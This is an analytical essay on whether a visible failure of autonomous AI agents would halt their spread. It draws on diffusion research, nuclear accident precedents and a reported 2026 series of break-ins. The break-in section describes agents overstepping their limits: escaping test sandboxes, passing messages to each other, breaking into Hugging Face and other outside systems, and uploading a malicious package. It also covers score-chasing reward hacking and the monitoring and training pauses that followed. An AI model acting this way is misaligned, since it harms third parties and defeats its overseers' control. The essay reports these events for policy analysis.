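# Whether a visible failure of autonomous AI would halt its spread

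## What a visible failure is, and what it would mean for it to halt AI

Public disasters have sometimes ended the use of a technology and sometimes only changed the rules for it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, a referendum in Italy led the country to close all its nuclear power plants. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the United States phased in double hulls for tankers and continued to ship oil. A disaster caused by AI systems that act without a person approving their actions might have either effect. The question became practical in July 2026, when AI labs began to disclose that their systems had entered outside computers without permission.

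The size of the harm does not determine the reaction. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that activists have used to press for new policies, includes both cases above. It also includes the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which hurt nobody, yet AI Impacts counts it among the events behind a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified crops. Covid-19 killed millions, and the suspicion that it leaked from a laboratory led to some efforts to ban risky virus research but no significant change in policy. AI Impacts says it checked some of its cases only lightly, so the catalogue is weak as a data set, but these cases still give some reason to doubt that the reaction to AI would be proportional to the damage.

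### Agents, autonomy and failures that people notice

The field has no accepted definition of "AI agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that the leading companies still disagree. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions involve action, so "AI agent" here means an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or using websites. For example, a system that opens an airline's site, picks a seat and pays for it is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to book a flight is not.

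Autonomy is how far an AI system acts without a person approving each consequential step. It is tempting to think that autonomy simply rises as models get better, but Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose it. They grade agents by the role left to the user:

- operator: the user runs the work and calls on the agent for help
- collaborator: the two share the planning and the tasks
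- consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice along the way
- approver: the agent comes back only when it gets stuck or needs a signature for something consequential
- observer: the user can read the logs and hit an emergency off-switch, and nothing else

The same model with the same tools can sit at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean roughly the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day with nobody watching, has a lot of autonomy and very little agency. An adopter who loses trust in an agent can therefore take away some of its tools or some of its autonomy and still keep the agent. An adopter here is a person, firm or public body that uses the technology, as distinct from the supplier that makes it.

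A visible failure is a harmful or alarming event that the public hears about and connects with an AI system acting on its own. If an agent corrupts a company's records but the company keeps it secret, or reporters blame a careless employee, public opinion of AI doesn't change.

People use "warning shot" less consistently. A topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, reserves it for a global catastrophe that makes people more careful about even worse ones, and suggests "warning sign" for anything milder. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies it to much milder cases, in which an early and fairly weak AI system seeks power in ways its makers did not intend, and they notice and correct it. The examples include lying to people, breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorised access to resources. The 2026 break-ins look much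 like that last example and nothing like a global catastrophe, so whether they count as warning shots depends largely on the definition. Here, the term means a visible failure short of catastrophe that could change how people judge the larger risk, though some people relax when they hear of a near miss.

### How use could change

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the people and organisations that could use it. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard textbook on the subject, Rogers (2003) describes its usual course as an S-shaped curve, with a few adopters at first, then a rush as people copy their peers, then a levelling off. His favourite case is hybrid seed corn in Iowa, which the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross studied in the 1940s. Of 259 farmers, 10% had adopted the seed by 1933 and 40% by 1936, and by 1941 all but two had. Rogers holds that nobody could have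 halted it after 1935, because by then the farmers were persuading each other. He may be right, but he was judging in hindsight and the seed never had a disaster, so the case is little guide to what a bad enough failure could do to a technology that is still spreading rapidly.

Discontinuance is a decision to reject an innovation after having adopted it. Rogers gives two reasons for it: the adopter becomes dissatisfied, or something better comes along. *Understanding Post-Adoption Behavior in the Context of Online Services* calls these disenchantment and replacement. Kielmeyer (2003), in *Discontinuance of Innovations*, surveyed 299 users of an educational product for home-schooling families and found that some stopped for a further reason, because the product had done its job. What other people in a user's circle did and thought about the product also helped predict whether that user kept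 it. So disenchantment may spread between people, much as enthusiasm did among the Iowa farmers, although one survey of home-schoolers is weak evidence about banks and hospitals. Kielmeyer also notes that discontinuance is among the least studied parts of diffusion research.

A visible failure would work mainly through disenchantment, and it could act on people who have not yet adopted AI agents, on people who have, or on both. Suppose 1,000 firms use agents, and each year 200 more start and 50 stop, so use grows by 150 firms a year. If a failure deters 150 of the new adopters each year, growth drops to zero even though existing users stop no faster than before. If it deters all 200, use shrinks by only 50 firms a year, and the last user leaves after 20 years. Use would collapse quickly only if many more existing users stopped, which is a much bigger step than not starting.

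These are the outcomes worth telling apart:

- Reversal: existing adopters give the technology up and use falls.
- Halt: growth in use stops.
- Pause: growth stops for a time and then resumes.
- Retreat from autonomy: the technology stays in use, but decisions it made alone go back to a person.
- Guardrails: the system still acts on its own, within new limits, checks or rules.
- No change: people hear about the failure and carry on as before.
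- Acceleration: use or development speeds up because of the failure.

A visible failure could accelerate AI by causing something like a "Sputnik moment", which AI Impacts explains as a country seeing that a competitor has an ability it lacks and deciding that it must act. If an AI agent broke into a well-defended network, the break-in would be alarming, but it would also demonstrate an ability that others might want.

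A guardrail and a retreat from autonomy are the easiest responses to confuse. Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds, and over one weekend the agent pays out a large sum on bogus claims. Capping the agent's refunds at $50 would be a guardrail, because the agent would still decide alone below the cap. Having a clerk approve each refund would be a retreat, because the agent would then only recommend. If the agent paid small refunds and the clerk decided on large ones, the rule would be a guardrail for the small claims and a retreat for the large.

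In every version, the shop still pays its AI supplier and would still report using an agent in a survey, so adoption figures alone cannot show whether it has retreated. Adding a clerk does not guarantee a retreat either. Feng and colleagues worry about users who become inattentive and rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes, and a clerk who clicks "approve" 400 times a day has formal control while the agent still makes the decisions.

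### What makes a reversal more likely

Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues warn against treating decline as innovation in reverse in *Technologies in Decline*, a 2023 collection of studies on how technologies fall out of use. Vested interests can get in the way of decline, and it can be reversed, as when governments that had been phasing out coal power bring it back. The technology's stage of development also matters. *Destabilisation and discontinuation of and by innovation* distinguishes promising innovations that fail while still being put into practice from mature systems that erode. AI agents are probably somewhere between the two, so analogies with long-established industries are a little unreliable.

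Four conditions seem to favour reversal: few decision-makers, modest payoffs, an available substitute, and blame that falls on the technology itself. The European Union's phase-out of the incandescent light bulb met the first three, although energy waste prompted it rather than an accident. *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem* (Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser, 2014) treats the phase-out as a deliberate act of government. A single EU regulation removed 100-watt bulbs in 2009 and tightened the limits in steps until September 2012. The phase-out cost little, and efficient bulbs were already on sale. Lamp makers did not resist, and their federation had even considered proposing a phase-out before any regulation existed. AI agents look like a harder case on most of these conditions, but each difference still needs testing.

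**Decision-makers.** Rogers contrasts choices that each user makes alone with choices that a few people in authority make for everyone. The authority's choice usually spreads faster but may not last. From 1974 a US federal law required new cars to refuse to start until the people in front had buckled up, and drivers hated it so much that Congress reversed it about a year later. With AI, the decision seems to be spread among a great many parties: labs in several countries, the firms that use their models, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, which its maker cannot withdraw because its files are public. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* argues that the number of actors able to build advanced systems will tend to grow, making it more likely that at least one will be reckless. However, if most agents run on models from a handful of companies, fewer parties may be able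 to halt them than the number of users suggests.

**Payoffs.** Few people stood to lose much with the old light bulb, but people pursue advanced AI for gains that include profit, military strength and cures for disease. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* expects some actors to press on for these gains even when they suspect that the systems are unsafe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work). In the model, the winner takes nearly everything, so a higher estimate of the damage from a disaster barely changes the decision to go first. But the model describes labs racing for supremacy, so it may not apply to a shop that wants to save on clerks' wages. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also points out that drug companies compete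 fiercely without abandoning safety, possibly because regulation and liability keep standards from falling.

**Substitutes.** A substitute is another way to do the same job that an adopter could return or switch to. Adopters may keep the original even when a substitute exists. In *Technologies in Decline*, Frédéric Goulet describes the rise of biological pest control in Argentina and Brazil, where officials and manufacturers promoted it alongside chemical pesticides and refused to treat the two as rivals. For an AI agent, the obvious substitute is the person who did the work before, provided the firm still employs someone who knows how. Another is the same model with a person approving its actions. This option is cheap and readily available, but it reduces the AI's autonomy while keeping the AI in use.

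**Blame.** People can blame a failure on the firm involved, on whoever was using the system, or on the technology as a whole. Blame spillover is the spread of distrust from the firm or system that failed to others of the same kind, and it can start without good evidence. Mad cow disease spread because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal, which had nothing to do with genetic modification. AI Impacts nonetheless links the scare to a rise in opposition to genetically modified crops across much of Europe, followed by national bans and a de facto EU moratorium. An AI failure would usually be linked to a particular company, and that company's rivals would have good reason to keep the blame on it. It is much less clear whether the public would remember the company's name or only that "an AI" did it.

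Different expectations about these conditions lead to three positions. The first is that a frightening enough failure would turn society against AI and reduce its use. The second is that governments and companies would add safety rules, and AI agents would keep spreading under those rules. The third is that a failure would change little, and might even speed up AI's spread, because the people with the most to gain would still be making the decisions.

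## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and how labs, governments and the public reacted

The closest thing so far to a test of these three positions began on July 16, 2026, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. On July 21, OpenAI said its own models had broken in while looking for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their models.

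### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's fullest account of what went wrong is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 exercises in attacking software, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately from one another, but those stuck on the unsolved exercises rarely gave up. They found a way to leave each other messages, then a way onto the internet, where they searched for solutions and settled on Hugging Face as a likely place to find them. From July 10 they entered Hugging Face's systems, ran code on dozens of its servers, and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

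None of this raised the agents' scores. Many had found an acceptable answer days earlier and kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it.

No person directed the break-in. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data. An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

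This was a serious breach for Hugging Face. Its staff had to reconstruct the agents' actions from more than 17,000 recorded events, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) lists five customer datasets among the things the agents reached, all apparently related to the test. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached users, although Dubach points out that the agents may have had the access to make one.

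The effects elsewhere were small. OpenAI (2026) reported in its first disclosure and the updates to it that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It later added that its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and staff repaired it and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. A security alert led to the discovery on July 19. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its existing monitoring, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, an ordinary guardrail that OpenAI already had could have prevented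 the worst of the incident, which makes it easier to argue for more guardrails than for giving up agents.

The news spread widely. The German broadcaster DW reported it the next day in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), so the event counts as a visible failure. OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

Hugging Face was forgiving towards OpenAI. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed that OpenAI had acted without malicious intent. A language model had helped Hugging Face to spot the intrusion, and AI agents had analysed the logs. OpenAI then gave the company access to its models for security work, and Delangue called for "broad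 access to AI for every defender". The main victim of the break-in therefore wanted AI to be used more widely, but it is not a typical victim because AI is its business.

### More labs and many more incidents

Anthropic disclosed its first cases at the end of July. By September it had reported four in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had broken out of a closed environment. One of the Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

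Anthropic still blamed the models as well as the mistake. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, which *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company called "motivated reasoning". They had also pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

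Meta disclosed its own testing incident in early August. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini models had entered three companies' systems. By then, agents from four rival labs had entered outside systems during testing, which made it hard to blame the failures on carelessness at one firm.

On September 26 the news site Axios reported a much higher count of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, most with no known harm in the real world. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, passed the report on and reasonably asked about the rest. But a total like this depends heavily on what counts as an incident. In OpenAI's July updates alone, the agents' activities ranged from taking over part of a company's platform to posting text on a public website without breaking into anything, and a few dozen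 such takeovers would be much more alarming than tens of thousands of such posts.

### What the labs changed

OpenAI took the research model out of use and paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A model can learn to earn the reward by cheating, and both OpenAI and Anthropic named this stage as a source of the problem. According to Nolan, OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks. It covered the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic announced around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

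These pauses applied only to training, and both companies kept selling their existing products. US businesses' reported use of AI was still rising in October. The pauses could have slowed diffusion indirectly by delaying better models, and OpenAI does mention significant costs and delays to its research. But the delays to its products cannot have been very long. OpenAI was still describing its Astra model as upcoming in August, and by early November the programmer Simon Willison was using GPT-6 Astra to redraw a chart for his blog post *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

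Both labs also added monitoring. OpenAI now requires software to read the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and to page staff when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff on duty are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic built a system that blocks any apparent attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also now blocks most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Nolan adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but the move began in April, so the break-ins cannot have prompted it.

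These measures add safeguards, but the agents still act alone in training and testing, and a person steps in only when something looks wrong. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic. This may well be sensible, since a person can't keep up with thousands of agents, but it would make the company rely more on autonomous software.

Outsiders reviewed the incidents too. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the agents had done, and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study why the agents had done it. Redwood said the agents were trying to get a high score, and did not describe a long-term scheme. Anthropic also brought in METR. OpenAI chose its reviewers, but METR and Redwood published their findings separately, which is better than a company reviewing itself.

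Many of the labs' employees wanted more than this. On July 28 over 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development of the most advanced AI if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter. That is possible, but OpenAI's agents had just taken control of one of its own research clusters, which gave the company a more immediate reason to stop.

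Amodei went further in the autumn. In September he called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for the leading labs. It would require:

- risk assessments, along with testing by outsiders
- evaluators working inside the labs
- a government power to block risky training
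- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much stronger model to help build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause, and this plan would not take agents away from their users. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, nevertheless dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own benefit. His suspicion has some basis, since strict rules are easier for a rich lab to meet than for a new competitor, but the rules could still reduce the risk.

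The labs' motives were probably mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public at valuations around a trillion dollars, and Nolan describes them as competing to look the most safety-conscious without losing customers to a faster rival. Each lab decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

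### What the US government did

Before the break-ins, a June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, had told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the leading AI companies met officials at the White House on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, to clear up confusion about the rules. The framework stayed largely out of public view.

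Congress had no shortage of proposals:

- Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, with tests of advanced models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.
- Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on an AI safety bill of their own.
- John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which the press called a "kill switch" bill.
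- Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Warner's bill was probably not a response to the break-ins. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* describes a draft of a speech Warner planned to give on July 21, the day OpenAI came forward. In it he called the possible effects of AI catastrophic but conceded that "we're not putting this genie back in the bottle". He seems to have wanted to regulate AI while assuming that it would keep spreading.

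By mid-September the break-ins had clearly made AI a more urgent issue in Congress, but the Senate bills on it did not advance. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, covered Hawley and Blumenthal's push for a vote. Senators were already saying that none of the bills would move, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block by objecting. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported on September 17 that the attempt had failed. About two weeks later, a Republican objection blocked Warner's bill too. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, notes that two of Warner's other bills,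 on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate.

Timing was part of the problem. Congress had less than four months between the first disclosure and the midterm elections in early November, which is little time to pass any law. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections had essentially gone. Later that month, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that talks between the parties had stalled, and they doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the vote. It is uncertain whether a failure in a quieter year would have produced a law.

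President Trump signed two documents on September 29. One was Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. A week earlier, Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called the order an attempt to rebrand AI amid calls to rein it in.

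The order has already complicated one measure of AI's spread. Willison found that since October 19, the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses has asked whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly AI. If the reported figures jump or fall later in 2026, the new name could be one reason.

The other document, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, had more to do with the break-ins. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Mascellino describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, an internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and independent board members should oversee everyone involved. The accord also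 includes a line that companies should make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which Mascellino links to the summer's disclosures.

The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to its text, it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. OpenAI had already said it was doing many of the things in the accord, such as outside reviews and oversight by a safety committee. None of the four layers requires a person to approve what an agent does.

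Three days before the signing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, had accused the administration of doing nothing: "No investigation, no statement, no product recall". He also hinted at financial ties between OpenAI and people close to the president, without evidence that these had affected policy. He wanted a temporary recall of general-purpose agents until the companies could control them, which would have halted the spread of these agents and, for some adopters, reversed it.

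The accord partly answered Marcus, since it was at least a public commitment. He had a stronger case on the recall. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June, which showed that the government could do this to a lab, but by late September it had not done so in response to the break-ins.

The lack of binding rules was deliberate administration policy, and the break-ins did not change it. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

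### What the public thought

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted from September 24 to 28. In it, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% wanted it faster. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too quickly.

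About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an important priority for the government, with little difference between the parties. They also gave similar weight to promoting technological innovation, so wanting control does not necessarily mean wanting less AI. The guardrail position more or less depends on people wanting both.

Only 31% of respondents approved of how Trump was handling AI. Asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Neither party had an obvious advantage on the issue just before an election, which may help to explain why there was so little legislation despite such a large majority.

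The poll cannot show that the break-ins changed anyone's mind. AP-NORC interviewed people two months after the first disclosures, and without results for the same question from before July, the 64% could reflect a view Americans had held for years. Concern about jobs could also account for much of it, since about eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. The answers are also about what the government should do, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still use it at work every day.

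### Why the break-ins are a weak test

The break-ins are a weak test of all three positions because they did little damage to ordinary people. Nobody is known to have died, and daily life went on much as before. Most people could learn about the break-ins only from the news, unlike the Chernobyl disaster, which forced people from their homes. The best-documented victim was a technology company that understood what had happened and quickly reconciled with the lab responsible.

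The break-ins also happened inside the labs' own training and tests. OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards its customers get, to see what the models could do. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. A bank or shop that used agents could reasonably decide that its own were much safer than the ones in the headlines. Since it had no accident of its own to explain to customers, it had no particular reason to switch them off.

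For that reason, continued business use after July is weak evidence of what adopters would do if agents running in their own offices lost people's savings or shut down a hospital. The break-ins are better evidence about the labs and the US government, because both had to decide how to respond. The labs stopped some training for a few weeks, and the government settled for promises. Both might do much more after a deadly failure, but the events of 2026 are a poor basis for estimating how much.

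## The view that a disaster would turn society against AI

Most people who expect a backlash against AI think it would follow a failure worse than the 2026 break-ins, such as one that kills people or cuts off a service the public depends on. They expect the public to turn against AI in general, and governments to restrict it so heavily that it stops spreading. Their main precedent is nuclear power. Several countries stopped building reactors, and a few closed the ones they had, after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

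### Who fears a backlash and who wants one

In 2025 Just Security, a US site about law and national security, published an essay warning of AI's "Chernobyl moment". It argues that a single large disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could destroy public trust, especially as most Americans are already more concerned than excited about AI. It predicts that harsh regulation would follow, new medicines would be delayed, and China could overtake the United States. To prevent this, the essay recommends fairly light measures, including a federal system for reporting AI incidents and government experts who can test advanced models. The essay was addressed to an administration that wanted American dominance in AI, which was some reason to present safety as a way to protect the industry.

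Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, fears much the same thing. He gave a prize lecture in February 2026 that the Royal Society advertised as *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026). According to RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), he thinks commercial pressure to release products quickly will lead to a major failure, which could permanently damage trust in AI. His examples include a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He has compared such a failure to the loss of the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937.

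Sceptics often bring up Covid-19, which killed millions of people without making governments take pandemics much more seriously. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that people saw the pandemic as a natural event, with only some boring institutional failures to complain about, whereas a reactor accident gives them an industry to blame. The post predicts a near shutdown of AI research if the press could blame millions of deaths on one big technology company's AI lab. AI companies would then face obstacles ranging from the kind of approvals that drug makers need to the barriers that face a new nuclear company.

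Millions of deaths is an extreme example, and the post describes it as unlikely because an AI capable of it could probably kill everyone. One reader agreed that a large disaster would bring strong regulation, but thought a small one was more likely and would not bring it. The prediction is also about research. A government could close a lab and leave the models it had already sold running in thousands of companies, so AI could keep spreading for some time after the research stopped.

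Gary Marcus, by contrast, wants society to stop using some AI now, and he asked for stronger measures as the 2026 incidents accumulated. On August 31, in an interview with Brangham for *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026), he called for a law requiring companies to follow best practices, with criminal liability for those that ignored it and caused harm. Nine days later, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he called for a public boycott. On October 10, after a New York Times report on rogue agents at Anthropic, he again called for a recall in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), comparing the agents to "a car with defective brakes".

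The car comparison makes the recall sound more moderate than the boycott, because carmakers repair recalled cars and return them, and few people give up driving. The recall, which Marcus demanded but did not predict, would also pause only one kind of product, though an important one. Chatbots and other AI without open-ended internet access would stay on the market.

A few people go further and hope for a limited disaster, because they believe nothing else will stop the labs before an AI kills everyone. The LessWrong post is sympathetic to them, but its writer does not expect them to get their wish.

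### Nuclear power after its accidents

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and the control panel did not show the operators that cooling water was escaping. About half of the reactor's core melted. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, gives an estimated dose of 0.08 millisieverts for people within 16 km, compared with the 2 millisieverts or so that Europeans get from natural sources each year. Studies have not linked any deaths or illnesses to the accident.

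The Three Mile Island accident caused a panic anyway. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks earlier, and the plant's operator had to take back its reassurances. US support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *Don't let nuclear accidents scare you away from nuclear power* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020).

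Chernobyl and Fukushima were much worse. The Chernobyl explosion spread radioactive material over large parts of Europe, and the Soviet authorities evacuated about 115,000 people within weeks. At Fukushima, a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems, and about 85,000 people had to leave their homes. Both accidents changed opinion well beyond the countries where they happened. In CBS News polls quoted in *Three Mile Island and the Exaggerated Risk of Nuclear Power*, American support for new plants was 34% after Chernobyl, recovered to 57% by 2008, and dropped to 43% after Fukushima. The recovery suggests that even a serious accident need not turn people against a technology for good.

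Governments' responses varied a great deal:

| Country | Response | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No law against nuclear power after Three Mile Island | Regulators issued no construction permits from 1980 to 2011 |
| Sweden | Voted in 1980, after Three Mile Island, to phase out nuclear power | About two thirds of its plants were still running at the end of 2010 |
| Italy | Voted in 1987, after Chernobyl, and closed all four of its plants | Remained without nuclear power |
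| Finland | Stopped plans for new reactors after Chernobyl | Began building one by 2005 |
| Japan | Shut down all its reactors after Fukushima | Restarted some of them |
| Germany | Decided after Fukushima to close all 17 of its reactors | Closed the last in 2023 |

Domestic politics explains some of the variation. Csereklyei draws on the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who concluded that Sweden would not have held its referendum without Three Mile Island, but that short-term party interests shaped how politicians responded. The Swedish government let utilities load fuel into new plants after the vote, and it refused to speed up the phase-out after Chernobyl despite intense public pressure. Germany had decided to leave nuclear power in 2000 and then extended the lives of its reactors shortly before Fukushima, so the accident revived a plan that already had strong support.

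Italy and Germany reversed course on nuclear power, while the United States had an unusual halt in which regulators stopped issuing permits but utilities finished many of the reactors they were already building. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* shows that the number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990. Nuclear power's share of US electricity grew from 11% to 19% over the same period. A backlash against AI could similarly lead companies to cancel new projects but keep the agents they had already paid for.

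### How much of the decline the accidents caused

The US figures are awkward for anyone who blames the collapse in orders on Three Mile Island, because it came about four years too early. These are the Energy Information Administration's counts:

| Year | New reactor orders | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
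| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |

US utilities cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they ordered up to 2003, and 53 of those cancellations came before 1979. Koomey and Hultman point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011) that every reactor ordered after 1973 was eventually cancelled.

Koomey and Hultman think that economic problems did more damage than the accident. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but after the oil shocks it grew by about 3%. Utilities had planned for the faster rate, so by 1975 they had 35% more capacity than they needed at peak times, instead of the 15% to 20% they normally aimed for. Interest rates then rose to around 20%, which was ruinous for anyone borrowing to build a reactor over many years. Some utilities had also started construction with as little as 10% of the design finished. France, Germany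 and Britain also had rising costs and delays, without a comparable accident.

Researchers who compare countries disagree about whether the 1979 Three Mile Island accident reduced reactor construction outside the United States. Just Security cites an estimate that the accident was associated with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. Csereklyei studied 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, taking account of their energy use, and found no worldwide effect. An earlier study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which Csereklyei reviews, did find one. But construction starts had already fallen sharply around the world from 1977, so comparing the years before and after 1979 could overstate the accident's effect, and the 72% figure is probably too high.

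The evidence on Chernobyl is stronger. Fuhrmann and Csereklyei both found that it reduced reactor construction internationally, although Csereklyei found that the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that democracies with nuclear power had been adding about one reactor each per year. After Chernobyl, the rate fell immediately to less than one every two years, and eventually to zero. The decline was much smaller in other countries.

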